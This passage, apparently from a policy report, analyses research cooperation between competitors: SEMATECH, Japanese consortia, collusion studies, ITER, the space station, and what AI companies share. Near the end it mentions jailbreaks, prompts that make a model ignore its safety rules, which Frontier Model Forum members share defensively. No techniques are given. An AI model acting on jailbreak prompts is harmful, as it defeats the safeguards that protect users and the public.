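On average, the six members spent 10.5% of their sales on research before SEMATECH and 11.4% afterwards. Among the other companies, the figure rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. But some of that rise may have come from new companies that did more research than the ones they replaced, so Irwin and Klenow compared each company with its own record, allowing for its age, its research spending the year before and industry-wide changes. They concluded that membership had lowered research spending by about 1.4 percentage points of sales. For the members in the sample, this came to roughly $300 million a year, or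 9% of what all the companies in the sample would otherwise have spent.

They also worked out what such a fall would mean if SEMATECH had simply replaced the members' own work. Suppose a company does an amount R of its own research, the members together pay D in dues, and the government doubles the dues. The company's effective research is then

R + 2θD

where θ is the amount of its own research that each dollar of SEMATECH's research replaces. If 14 companies of equal size each pay 1% of sales, D equals 14% of one company's sales and 2D equals 28%. A company can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales and still have as much effective research as before. Its total spending, which includes the dues, falls by 28θ − 1.

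If a member's total research spending, including dues, fell by 1.4% of sales, then dues of 1% of sales replaced about 2.4% of sales in its own research. A company with $1 billion of chip sales would pay SEMATECH $10 million, cut its own research by $24 million and save $14 million. For every dollar it paid, a member would get the results of $28 of research, so each dollar that SEMATECH spent would replace only about 9 cents of research at any one member (28θ = 2.4, so θ = 0.086).

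The formula greatly overstates SEMATECH's budget, because the largest members paid far less than 1%. With the real budget of about $200 million, savings of $300 million among six companies imply that each SEMATECH dollar replaced roughly 30 cents of research spending at each of them. Even at that rate, a typical member would not otherwise have done most of SEMATECH's research itself. A speaker on a National Academies panel said that companies had supported SEMATECH because they thought no company could develop the technology alone. If so, there was less duplicated research to eliminate.

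Part of the members' saving also came from the government, which was paying about $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research spending, but only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total spending on research, and two said it had let them spend less.

### Checking the estimate

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the published results, even with the same data, code and statistics program. In the main table, Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One of the estimates was also wrong by a factor of about 100.

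The table below gives Flamm and Wang's estimates of how membership changed research spending, in percentage points of sales. The weighted estimates give more weight to companies with more assets. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Companies and period | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample, as published | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
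| Original sample, recalculated | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Only makers of a broad range of chips, to 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| All makers and designers of integrated circuits, to 1993 | 0.07 (0.80) | −1.21 (0.52) |
| The same groups with more companies, to 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) |

The weighted estimates of the change in members' spending are all negative, while the unweighted ones range from zero to an implausibly large fall. The evidence that members spent less therefore depends heavily on the largest companies.

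The comparison group was also poor. Of the 71 companies, 12 did not make or design semiconductors, 11 made only simple parts such as single transistors, and 10 designed chips but did not manufacture them. Only 11 made a broad range of chips, and six of those were the SEMATECH members, which left five companies that closely resembled them.

Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years, but this made the estimates less precise. SEMATECH changed so much over the decade that a single figure for its effect may not make sense. The result can also be biased when the data cover few years, because the equation both gives each company its own baseline and includes its spending in the previous year. When Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the original sample with a method that avoids this bias, the estimates became too imprecise to establish a fall or rule one out.

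They also disagreed with the reasoning. In the duopoly model, firms that decide on research jointly do less of it when little of their knowledge leaks to each other, so a fall in spending does not prove that the members were sharing results. Sharing can also increase spending. Suppose two firms each need €60 million of basic work before they can start a €30 million project of their own that would earn €80 million. Each would have to spend €90 million to earn €80 million, so neither starts. If they split the basic work, each spends €60 million and both go ahead. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to €120 million, even though they do the basic work only once.

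Flamm and Wang cautiously agreed that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they were sure that many members found the consortium worth the money. After federal funding ended in 1996, the members paid more than they had before.

### Cheaper research and faster competition

Members that spent less on research may have competed just as hard, because they could use the savings against each other. Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through more efficient production and fewer faulty chips. Intel and AMD, both members, spent much of the same period in court over AMD's right to sell copies of Intel's processors.

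Share prices also suggest that members kept competing. Flamm and Wang describe a doctoral study by John Horrigan, who measured how investors reacted when SEMATECH announced technical progress. The announcements clearly raised the value of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on the value of members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and AMD. This would make sense if the chip sellers competed so hard that they passed most of the savings on to their customers, though investors may instead have expected the research to be more useful to computer makers.

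Later, SEMATECH helped the whole industry move faster. Chip makers introduce manufacturing technology in generations, each with smaller features than the last, and in the early 1990s a new generation arrived about every three years. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how SEMATECH set out in 1992 to cut this to two years. Its main tool was a roadmap, a shared plan of which technologies the next chips would need and when each had to be ready. A new generation needs dozens of machines and materials from different suppliers, and one late item can hold up the rest. The roadmap showed suppliers what to work on and directed extra research to the most likely causes of delay.

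The first official roadmap, in 1994, still allowed three years for each generation, but the next generation came a year early. The 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year pace. Flamm thinks the roadmap helped speed up development, but notes that competition was increasing around the world anyway. Flamm estimates that the faster pace accounted for roughly a tenth of the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices in the late 1990s. Flamm was one of the American officials who had encouraged SEMATECH to admit foreign companies, so this is partly an insider's account.

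Each new generation was expensive, and some in the industry repeatedly called for a return to the three-year pace, but that did not happen. A company that slowed down gained no advantage if its rivals slowed too, and could lose a great deal if they didn't. The roadmap had helped companies go faster, but it gave them no way to hold each other to a slower schedule. AI developers that share research plans could easily end up in the same position, even if most would prefer to go more slowly.

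### Letting the foreigners in

SEMATECH began working with foreign chip makers in 1995, on equipment for larger silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. It created an international branch in 1998 and became fully international a year later. By 1999 American companies had recovered much of the ground they had lost to Japan, and Flamm says this recovery was critical to winning political support for admitting foreigners. The Americans therefore opened the consortium to their rivals after they had come to fear them less, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that joint research will calm a rivalry at its height.

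It is also unclear how much credit SEMATECH deserves for the recovery. Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar fell sharply at about the time SEMATECH started, that a trade agreement with Japan limited foreign competition, and that demand shifted from memory chips to microprocessors. All three changes helped American companies.

SEMATECH's early success, real or apparent, led Japanese companies to form their own consortium, Selete, in the mid-1990s. They modeled it on SEMATECH, and Korea's Samsung was the only foreign member. Japan's joint projects had inspired SEMATECH, so each country had now copied the other's way of cooperating in order to compete. Consortia can also duplicate each other's work, as companies can. According to LaPedus, in *Consortium Mania Sweeps 450mm Landscape*, SEMATECH and a Japanese-led group both worked on the larger wafers, and the industry's move to them was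 badly coordinated.

The groups later cooperated more closely. From the late 1990s they sponsored a single international roadmap, along with industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Samsung became a full member of SEMATECH. NEC, which SEMATECH had turned away in 1988, eventually joined a branch that worked on manufacturing, but it did not get access to the most advanced research, which members shared with each other.

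### Consortia in Japan

SEMATECH is only one case, and what happened there may have depended on the chip industry. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government helped to organise between 1980 and 1992. They counted the patents that each member took out in a consortium's field before, during and after the joint project, and compared members with similar companies that had not joined.

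Branstetter and Sakakibara found that members' patents rose about 5% relative to those of non-members, after allowing for lasting differences between companies and between fields. A simple comparison suggests a larger gain, but the companies that join consortia may have been about to do well in the field anyway.

Branstetter and Sakakibara also tested two predictions of the economic models. Joint research should work better when the members can learn a lot from each other, and worse when they sell the same products. If Alder and Birch both cut their costs and then compete on price, their customers get most of the benefit, so neither has much reason to put effort into the joint work. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how much members could learn from each other by comparing the fields in which the members held patents. They measured competition by counting how many of 591 narrowly defined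 product markets each pair of companies shared. On average, a member competed with any given partner in only about 17% of its own markets.

The results supported the first prediction. When the same company took part in several consortia, it tended to patent more in the ones where the other members worked on similar technology. An increase of one standard deviation in technological similarity was associated with about 14% more American patents. The same increase in product competition was associated with about 8% fewer, but this result was weaker. In the strictest comparison it was about the same size but no longer statistically significant, and in a smaller sample it changed sign. Consortia also did better when their research was more basic. The size of the budget made surprisingly little difference, though the budget figures were rough.

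The negative estimate, though weak, suggests that companies selling the same products kept competing after they joined a consortium, and that this hindered the research. If joining had ended their competition, selling the same products should not have mattered much. These results cannot show directly whether the consortia reduced competition, because patents do not measure how hard companies compete.

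The members' behaviour is better evidence. Some told Branstetter and Sakakibara in interviews that when a technology looked commercially promising, they often ran a parallel programme of their own so that they could turn it into products as soon as the consortium ended. These companies therefore kept duplicating research on the technologies they expected to be most profitable.

Member companies may also have held back discoveries. Before 1990 many patents from joint research belonged to the consortium, so a company that patented an invention early could lose control of it. The members' lead in patenting faded between about the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew again. Companies may have been waiting until they could patent inventions in their own names. But the same pattern would appear if they had simply done more of their own research after the joint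 work ended.

The government had also made cooperation easier by choosing partners with different strengths, who often did not compete directly, and by favouring markets where Japanese companies were still small. Leading AI developers overlap far more. They hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, which should help them learn from each other, but they also sell similar products to the same customers.

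The earlier study *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) found that joining a consortium often led companies to spend more on research, the opposite of the estimate for SEMATECH. A 1997 version attributed part of the gain in research productivity to knowledge spreading between members. This fits the duopoly model, in which joint decisions lead firms to do more research when much of it spills over. A consortium therefore won't necessarily shrink its members' research budgets or slow their development of new products.

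### What the 1984 Act allows

American antitrust law had discouraged competitors from doing research together. Congress relaxed it with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, partly because of Japan's joint projects. Without the Act, the companies could hardly have formed SEMATECH. Sovinsky explains that under the Act, partners notify the authorities of a joint venture and describe what they plan to do. If somebody later sues them, the court has to weigh the venture's benefits against its harm instead of treating it as automatically illegal. If the partners lose, they pay legal costs and only the actual damage for the activities they described, instead of the usual three times the damage. In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint production.

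The authorities mainly ask whether a venture would let its members slow research or narrow its scope. They are unlikely to object if at least three independent competitors could do comparable work. So the Act makes it easier for AI companies to share research that speeds them up, but a joint venture meant to slow them down would fail the first test. Even publicly supporting a slowdown carries some legal risk, as a lawsuit against four AI companies showed in September 2026.

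### When research partners fix prices

A research venture gives managers of competing companies a lawful reason to meet and exchange information, and they can also discuss prices when they meet. The venture can also discourage each company from breaking a secret agreement, because the others can respond by ending their research cooperation with it.

The chipmakers Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines. Micron also took part but escaped prosecution by cooperating with the authorities. Sovinsky notes that these companies had been partners in several research ventures, including SEMATECH. However, Micron had left SEMATECH in 1992, years before the price-fixing. Companies in the same industry tend to have many links, and sharing a research venture does not mean that they used it to fix prices.

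A direct test is difficult because successful price-fixers stay hidden. Sovinsky, who first published on the question as Michelle Goeree in a paper with Eric Helland, instead used a change in how the Justice Department treated companies that confessed to price-fixing. From 1993, the first company to confess escaped prosecution automatically if no investigation had started, and could escape it even if one had. In 1994 the department offered similar protection to individual employees. Confessions rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

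This made secret agreements riskier, because any partner might confess first, but it did not make joint research less useful. The change should therefore have reduced how often companies joined research ventures if some of them were joining partly to collude, and had no effect if they were joining only for the research.

Sovinsky applied this test to ventures that companies registered under the 1984 Act between 1986 and 2001. The probability of joining fell by an average of 41% among computer and chip makers, 34% among telecommunications companies and 33% among oil refiners. These figures depended heavily on how broadly Sovinsky defined each market, ranging from 21% to 90% for computers and chips. An earlier version of the study, written with Helland, put the average fall at 30%. A computer or chip company's chance of joining any particular venture in a given year was about 1%, so a 41% fall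 reduces it to about 0.6%.

Two other facts support Sovinsky's interpretation. The change in the law had no significant effect on companies' research spending or patents, so it probably did not work by making research less attractive. The Act was also extended in 1993, which should have encouraged more joint ventures and makes the fall harder to explain in other ways. But the internet boom began at about the same time, and telecommunications companies were reorganising. Sovinsky warns that the estimates may include some of these effects.

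*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) uses market shares to look for collusion in research joint ventures. If members use a venture to cut their costs, they can lower their prices and take customers from other firms, so their market share rises. If they use it to collude, they sell less in order to push prices up, and other firms pick up some of the customers they give up, so their share falls. A falling share therefore suggests that collusion had a stronger effect than better research.

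Duso and colleagues found no significant average change in the market shares of companies that joined ventures, but the results differed by type of partner. Companies that joined ventures with partners from other markets gained market share, as they should if the research was useful. Companies that joined ventures with direct competitors tended to lose market share, and the loss became significant when their ventures linked them to more than about 18% of their direct competitors at once. A company with eleven competitors would pass that threshold by sharing ventures with two of them.

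Market share can also fall without collusion. Horrigan found some evidence that companies outside SEMATECH benefited from its research. Outsiders that learn from a joint project without paying for it may gain on the members. Companies that are already losing market share may also be more eager to find partners. Duso and colleagues tried to correct for this by using information about the companies from before they joined, but such corrections are rarely complete.

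The two studies use different methods and reach similar conclusions, but they are not fully independent because both draw on the same records of American joint ventures. Together they make it likely that some competitors have used joint research to compete less on price. Neither shows that these companies develop new products more slowly. AI developers that colluded on prices would have more money to spend on chips and researchers, and they might race faster if each still wanted to build the best model first.

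## Fusion and space stations: joint projects between rival states

SEMATECH's members competed for customers, but for its first decade they were all American. The members of ITER and the International Space Station include governments that point nuclear weapons at each other and restrict the technology their companies may sell abroad, yet they have built very large machines together.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold extremely hot fuel away from the walls. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives the reactor's main goal as 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds at a time. The reactor will not generate electricity, but the project's members hope to learn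 enough from it to build power plants that do.

### Seven members and a machine in pieces

The ITER fusion project grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. Its members are now the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe took on about 45.5% of the construction and the others 9.1% each, according to ITER. The members agreed to deliver 90% of their contributions as finished parts and buildings instead of money.

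Each member has an agency that orders parts from domestic companies and ships them to France, so the member spends most of its contribution at home. Europe's agency has signed more than 1,400 contracts worth over €7 billion since 2007, according to Fusion for Energy's *F4E Highlights 2025* (2026).

The cheapest way to build a tokamak would probably be to have one good factory make each kind of part. ITER's members often did the opposite. The main magnets needed 88 km of cable made with niobium-tin, a superconductor, which carries current without resistance when it is very cold. ITER's *The end of a nine-year journey* (2017) gives the share that each of six members made:

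| Member | Share of the niobium-tin cable |
|---|---|
| Japan | 25% |
| Europe | 20.18% |
| South Korea | 20.18% |
| Russia | 19.3% |
| United States | 8% |
| China | 7.5% |

Some of this spreading was unavoidable. Before ITER, the world produced 15 tonnes of strand a year (Griffith, 2012, *Conductors for 6 out of 18 toroidal field coils manufactured*). ITER needed about 440 tonnes, which would have taken the old factories 29 years. But one or two countries could have expanded their factories, and limited capacity does not explain why the members negotiated such exact shares. They wanted their own companies to learn to make parts that every future fusion plant may need. Europe and Japan also split the 18 finished magnet coils, nine each, and Europe made a spare (World Nuclear News, *Toshiba completes initial toroidal field coil for ITER*).

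The members still bargain over who gets to learn what. A 2024 redesign called for 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with microwaves. The European Court of Auditors reports that Europe's agency offered to supply up to 16 of them in exchange for an equal cut in its cash payments to ITER. The agency wanted to strengthen European industry in a technology it considers critical.

Dividing the work this way makes mistakes harder to find and correct. South Korea and Europe each made some of the nine sectors of the reactor's steel chamber, and in 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of some sectors were too uneven to weld together as planned. The repairs took years. A single manufacturer could have made the same mistake, but it would have had only one factory to check and one chain of command to direct the repairs.

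### What the members have to share

The ITER treaty gives members more limited access to the project's intellectual property than the full access described in Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER completes fusion super magnet*. The treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), separates what a member invents while working on ITER from what it already knew or developed elsewhere, and has special rules for secrets.

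| What went into the part | For other members' public fusion research | For other members' commercial fusion plants |
|---|---|---|
| An invention made for ITER | A free licence | A licence on terms as good as anyone else gets |
| An earlier or separate invention, not secret | A free licence if ITER needs it | Best efforts to license it or make the part available |
| An earlier or separate trade secret | Best efforts to license it for a fee, or to sell the finished part | Best efforts to license it or make the part available |

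Suppose a Japanese company had a secret way of heat-treating magnet cable before it joined ITER, and a Chinese public laboratory now wants a similar magnet. The company can sell the laboratory a magnet and keep the method to itself. ITER's central organisation may use the method to run and repair the reactor but must keep it confidential. The ITER agreement also does not require any member to transfer technology against its own export-control laws.

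The members' agencies and contractors record inventions in a shared database, which *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes as a way of making inventions available to the other agencies. Others can then ask for a licence, but a company with a licence may still need years of practice to make the invention well. This is another reason for six members to make the same cable.

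### Late and expensive

ITER has been slow even for a large science project. According to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*, the original plan was for it to cost €5.9 billion and start in 2016. By 2016 the estimate had reached about €20 billion and construction was far from finished. ITER presented another plan in 2024. The last row of this table comes from the auditors, and the other rows come from ITER.

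| | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief low-energy test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| First use of the real fuel, deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 |

The nine-year delay to first operation overstates the setback, because the first test in the old plan would have had little scientific value. The most important experiments slipped by four years. ITER blamed the pandemic, parts that nobody had made before, quality faults and optimistic planning. National projects also run late, as the Super Collider did, so dividing the project among seven members is probably only part of the cause.

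The European Court of Auditors now puts Europe's share at €25.8 billion. If the other members' parts cost as much in proportion, the whole reactor would cost about €57 billion. This estimate is very rough because each member pays its own factories at local prices.

Construction has gone better since the new plan. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the nine sectors almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

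No ITER member has withdrawn. Any member except Europe could leave once the agreement had been in force for ten years, but it would still owe its share of the construction cost. Russia stayed after 2022, even as CERN was ending its cooperation with Russian institutes. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU as still relying on Russian expertise and technology for ITER. A Russian ring magnet of about 200 tonnes left St Petersburg in November 2022, nine months into the war, and reached the site in early 2023. CERN could replace Russia's contribution with money, but ITER would have needed another manufacturer for a one-off magnet.

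### Did ITER calm the fusion race?

For a while, ITER probably reduced the number of competing machines. In 2002, advisers to the US Energy Department recommended that the United States rejoin ITER, which it had left a few years earlier. If ITER did not go ahead, they wanted the United States to build a smaller reactor of its own, called FIRE. The United States rejoined in 2003 and never built FIRE. This is fairly good evidence because the advisers wrote down the alternative beforehand. However, Congress might have refused to pay for FIRE anyway.

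However, the competition to host ITER led to an additional tokamak. Japan and Europe both wanted the reactor, and the talks stalled for about two years. Japan gave way in 2005 in return for jobs, contracts and a joint research programme that included the new tokamak, JT-60SA, in Japan.

Each delay to ITER also delayed Europe's public fusion programme, which had planned its demonstration power plant around ITER's results. In the United States, ITER competed with domestic research for money. The Energy Department proposed closing a tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in its 2013 budget, while its payments to ITER were growing, and the machine shut down in 2016. Two years later several MIT researchers founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems, now one of the best-funded private fusion companies.

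By August 2025, that company had raised almost $3 billion and expected to switch on the tokamak it is building near Boston in 2027. The machine is much smaller than ITER and uses a newer superconductor that allows stronger magnets, so it has benefited little from ITER's cable factories. Another American company, Helion, has promised to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. In October 2025, the US government published a plan to help private companies reach commercial fusion by the mid-2030s.

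China has relied more on the state. World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026) reports that China wants commercial fusion by 2050. In 2025 it set up a state company, China Fusion Energy, with 15 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in capital. BEST, a separate tokamak in Hefei, is due to be completed in 2027. An American official estimated in 2024 that China was spending about $1.5 billion a year on fusion, nearly twice the American budget.

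China competes and cooperates on fusion at the same time. In September 2026 China Fusion Energy hosted an event in Vienna to present the country's plans, and opened it by signing a cooperation agreement with ITER.

European governments are also pursuing their own fusion programmes. The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026), published on 2 December, aims to make Europe the first to commercialise fusion and includes a new pilot plant alongside ITER. "We are here to win a global technology race," said the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, as quoted by Feore. Two weeks earlier, the French research minister had announced a separate ten-year national strategy while visiting the ITER site (World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026)). Britain, which had taken part in ITER through the EU,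 decided in 2023 not to rejoin and to spend up to £650 million on its own fusion programme.

ITER has contributed to some of this competition. Europe's agency plans to use what it has learned to help build demonstration power plants. It also hired the institute in Hefei behind BEST to make one of ITER's largest magnets, so a future competitor gained practice from work that Europe paid for. In June 2026 ITER's Council welcomed the transfer of knowledge to private fusion companies (ITER (2026)). The members see no conflict in this, since they always meant ITER to lead to an industry.

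ITER seems to have delayed the fusion race more than it prevented it. Governments shared the experiment while power plants were decades away, and started their own programmes in earnest when plants began to look possible. Better magnets and private money would probably have started the race even without ITER. The auditors warn that faster projects elsewhere could make ITER less relevant by the time it runs.

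### A station that neither side could run alone

The International Space Station began as two competing projects. In 1984 President Reagan announced an American station, later called Freedom, with Europe, Japan and Canada as partners. The Soviet Union already had stations in orbit and was planning another, Mir-2. In June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the American station, and Russia could not afford Mir-2. The two governments merged their plans a few months later, and the core of Mir-2 became Zvezda, the main Russian module.

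Since neither station was sure to be built alone, the merger may have removed no duplication at all.

Washington also wanted Russian rocket engineers to have peaceful work, so that they would not sell their skills to countries developing missiles. In the same negotiations, it pressed Russia to change a contract to supply India with rocket engines and the technology to make them. Russia delivered finished engines but kept the technology. This delayed India by many years, but it developed its own engine, which first flew successfully in 2014.

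The Russian and American halves of the station do different jobs. Even at 400 km, thin air slows the station, and it would eventually fall if nothing pushed it back up. For most of the station's life, the Russian side has provided that push, using engines on its modules and cargo ships. The American side supplies most of the electricity from large solar panels. Its heavy gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way without fuel, but Russian thrusters have to help when the gyroscopes can't absorb any more turning force.

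NASA had not planned to depend on Russia this much. Zvezda, which was to provide living quarters and engines, reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late, because the Russian government had not paid for the work on time. The United States built a backup propulsion module in case Zvezda never arrived, then put it in storage. The backup was duplication too, and it was sensible insurance against an unreliable partner.

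American law treated most spacecraft technology like weapons technology, so engineers often needed a licence to discuss it with Russians. The partners' 1998 agreement therefore has them share fairly freely the data needed to connect modules and operate them safely, but lets them restrict detailed designs and manufacturing methods. This works only if the connections between modules are simple and well defined. American modules run on about 120 volts and Russian ones on 28, so converters connect the two systems. For their adapters, the Americans bought finished docking mechanisms from Russia. Each side had to know the shape, strength and behaviour of the other's equipment where the two joined, but not how to make it.

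### After the invasion of Ukraine

The war ended most other cooperation in space. Russia withdrew its staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana, and the European Space Agency (ESA) gave up on launching its Mars rover with Russia. The head of the Russian space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, suggested that without Russian engines the station might fall on America or Europe.

But the station kept running. In July 2022 NASA and the Russian space agency agreed to carry each other's astronauts without payment, so that at least one American and one Russian would still be on board to operate each country's half if either country's spacecraft were grounded. Russia said that month that it would leave after 2024, but in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028.

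Neither side could easily leave the partnership. Russia would have lost the main purpose of its human spaceflight programme, and NASA would have had to find another way to keep the station in orbit. NASA has since begun to rely less on Russia. American cargo ships raised the station's orbit in 2022 and again in 2024, and NASA has hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will eventually bring the station down. Mutual dependence has protected the partnership, but that protection will weaken as the Americans need Russia less.

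The station seems to have done little to make the two governments less hostile elsewhere. It had been running for 13 years when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. NASA could then send astronauts up only on Russian spacecraft, at prices that later reached about $90 million a seat. The United States still imposed sanctions, but this dependence helps explain why NASA exempted the station when it suspended most other contacts with Russia.

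### China builds its own

China was never a partner in the International Space Station. Chinese officials said in 2007 that they hoped to join, but the United States was unwilling. American politicians worried that China would use civilian projects to acquire missile technology, and many objected to its record on human rights. In April 2011 Congress passed a spending law with a clause that bars NASA from working bilaterally with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies without specific permission. Congress has kept renewing the clause, which is known as the Wolf Amendment after the congressman Frank Wolf.

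China launched a small test laboratory, Tiangong-1, five months later. It launched the first module of its permanent station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed the basic station with a third module in 2022. Tiangong has a crew of three and about a quarter of the International Space Station's mass. Crews on the two stations do much of the same kind of research, such as growing crystals and studying how the body responds to weightlessness.

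China launched its own station after it was excluded, but the dates show that the amendment did not cause this. The Chinese government approved its human spaceflight programme in 1992, before Russia joined the American project, and a permanent station was the last of the programme's three stages. China approved the station itself in 2010, and Tiangong-1 must have been almost finished when Congress passed the amendment. A country that wanted to show that it could do everything the superpowers had done might well have built a station even as a full partner.

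In fusion, by contrast, China was a member of the joint project. It joined ITER's negotiations in 2003 and has delivered its parts, while also building its own reactors. Two cases in different technologies can't settle the question, but they suggest that admitting China to a joint project does not by itself stop it from running a rival program.

China's exclusion from the International Space Station (ISS) may have had more effect on other countries. With two stations in orbit, each side could recruit partners. China invited experiments from other countries through the United Nations, and in 2025 agreed to train Pakistani astronauts for Tiangong. ESA astronauts had trained with Chinese crews in 2017, but in 2023 ESA's director said the agency had neither the budget nor the political approval to join a second station. The division has extended to plans for a Moon base, with the United States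 leading one group of countries and China another. Russia joined China's group in 2021, though it is still an American partner on the ISS.

### Parts and borders in AI

AI developers can also exchange something finished without explaining how they made it. For example, a developer can let a partner send questions to a model on the developer's own computers while keeping the model weights and training methods to itself. A joint laboratory could work this way, with one member supplying computing power, another access to a model, and a third the results of safety tests. Governments that restrict exports of chips and model weights might accept this much more readily than a full merger.

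A joint AI project would probably save little duplicated work. ITER's members paid for parallel factories because they did not want to depend on someone else's skill, and governments are likely to feel the same about training AI models. Shared access to a model would also be easier to withdraw than ITER's hardware. Once a magnet is in France, its maker cannot easily take it back, whereas a developer can switch off access to a model in seconds. Partners who want the arrangement to survive a crisis would need to depend on each other, as the space station's partners did for power and propulsion.

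The second lesson is that excluding a rival can lead other countries to choose sides, as has happened in space. A joint AI laboratory set up by a group of allies without China could have the same effect. China already has its own AI programme, so a later increase in its spending would not by itself show that exclusion had caused it. Better evidence would be a change from the plans China had made before the laboratory was announced, or pressure on countries that had worked with both sides to choose one.

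## What competing AI companies already share

The leading AI companies exchange research papers, model weights, software standards, security warnings and, on one occasion, safety tests, though they do not run a joint laboratory. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early argument for this kind of cooperation as an answer to the race to the bottom on safety. They list five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to do their part, gains a lot if everybody cooperates, loses little if it cooperates and the others don't, gains little if the others cooperate and it doesn't, and does badly if nobody cooperates.

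These conditions predict fairly well what the companies share. Alder loses almost nothing if it warns Birch about a trick that gets past a model's safety rules and Birch never returns the favour, but Alder may lose its lead if it explains how it trained its best model.

### Research papers and open weights

AI companies used to publish much more about how they built their models. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its models on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the size, the data, the computing power and the training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months.

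Competing AI companies still publish plenty of research on safety and on how models work internally. They are much less open about how they chose their training data and which experiments failed, so their rivals keep spending money on the same failed experiments.

A company that releases a model's weights shares much more than it would by publishing a paper, because anybody can run the model, change it or train it further. But it usually keeps the training data and much of the method secret. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, which saves them the cost of training a model from scratch. The leading companies still train their own, since a model that is three months behind cannot keep them in the lead.

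Open weights can also make competitors hurry. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". That was only a statement of intent, and R1's quality and low price probably mattered as much as its open weights.

### Common connectors for AI agents

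In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for connecting AI models to other software, such as a calendar or a company's database, so that the models can use it to carry out tasks. Within five months, OpenAI and Google had both said they would support the protocol. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

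The standard saves repeated work. Connecting five companies' models to 200 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors. With a common standard, each company and each toolmaker writes its side once, for a total of 205. But the standard covers only the connection, and the companies don't share how they trained their models to use the tools well.

Sharing may also increase competition. A customer that has connected its software to one company's model can switch to another company's without rebuilding everything, so the companies have to work harder to keep their customers.

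### The Frontier Model Forum

The main body for sharing safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies founded in July 2023. Its director told Congress in June 2026 that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All six are American, so the Forum does not bring together developers from competing countries.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share certain information about their most advanced models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers weaknesses in the models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause great harm. The weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others,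 so a warning can save other companies from having to find it themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published a year later, reports that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop ways of handling questions that could help either a legitimate biologist or somebody making a weapon. The Forum's procedures protect intellectual property and are meant to comply with antitrust law, so members presumably don't share training methods or product plans. The Forum also intended to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership.

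Warnings about dangerous capabilities are the most delicate information for competing companies to share. If one company tells a competitor that its unreleased model can plan a serious cyberattack, the competitor can prepare its defences, but it also learns how far the first company has got. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two competitors that discover they are nearly level may take more risks. The first company therefore has a reason to keep its warning vague.

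Outsiders cannot check how much detail the companies give each other. A commenter writing under the heading *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know whether or how members enforce it. The commenter also sees an advantage in privacy, since a company's lawyers might let it show other developers worrying safety research that they would not let it publish. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

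### Cooperation against copying

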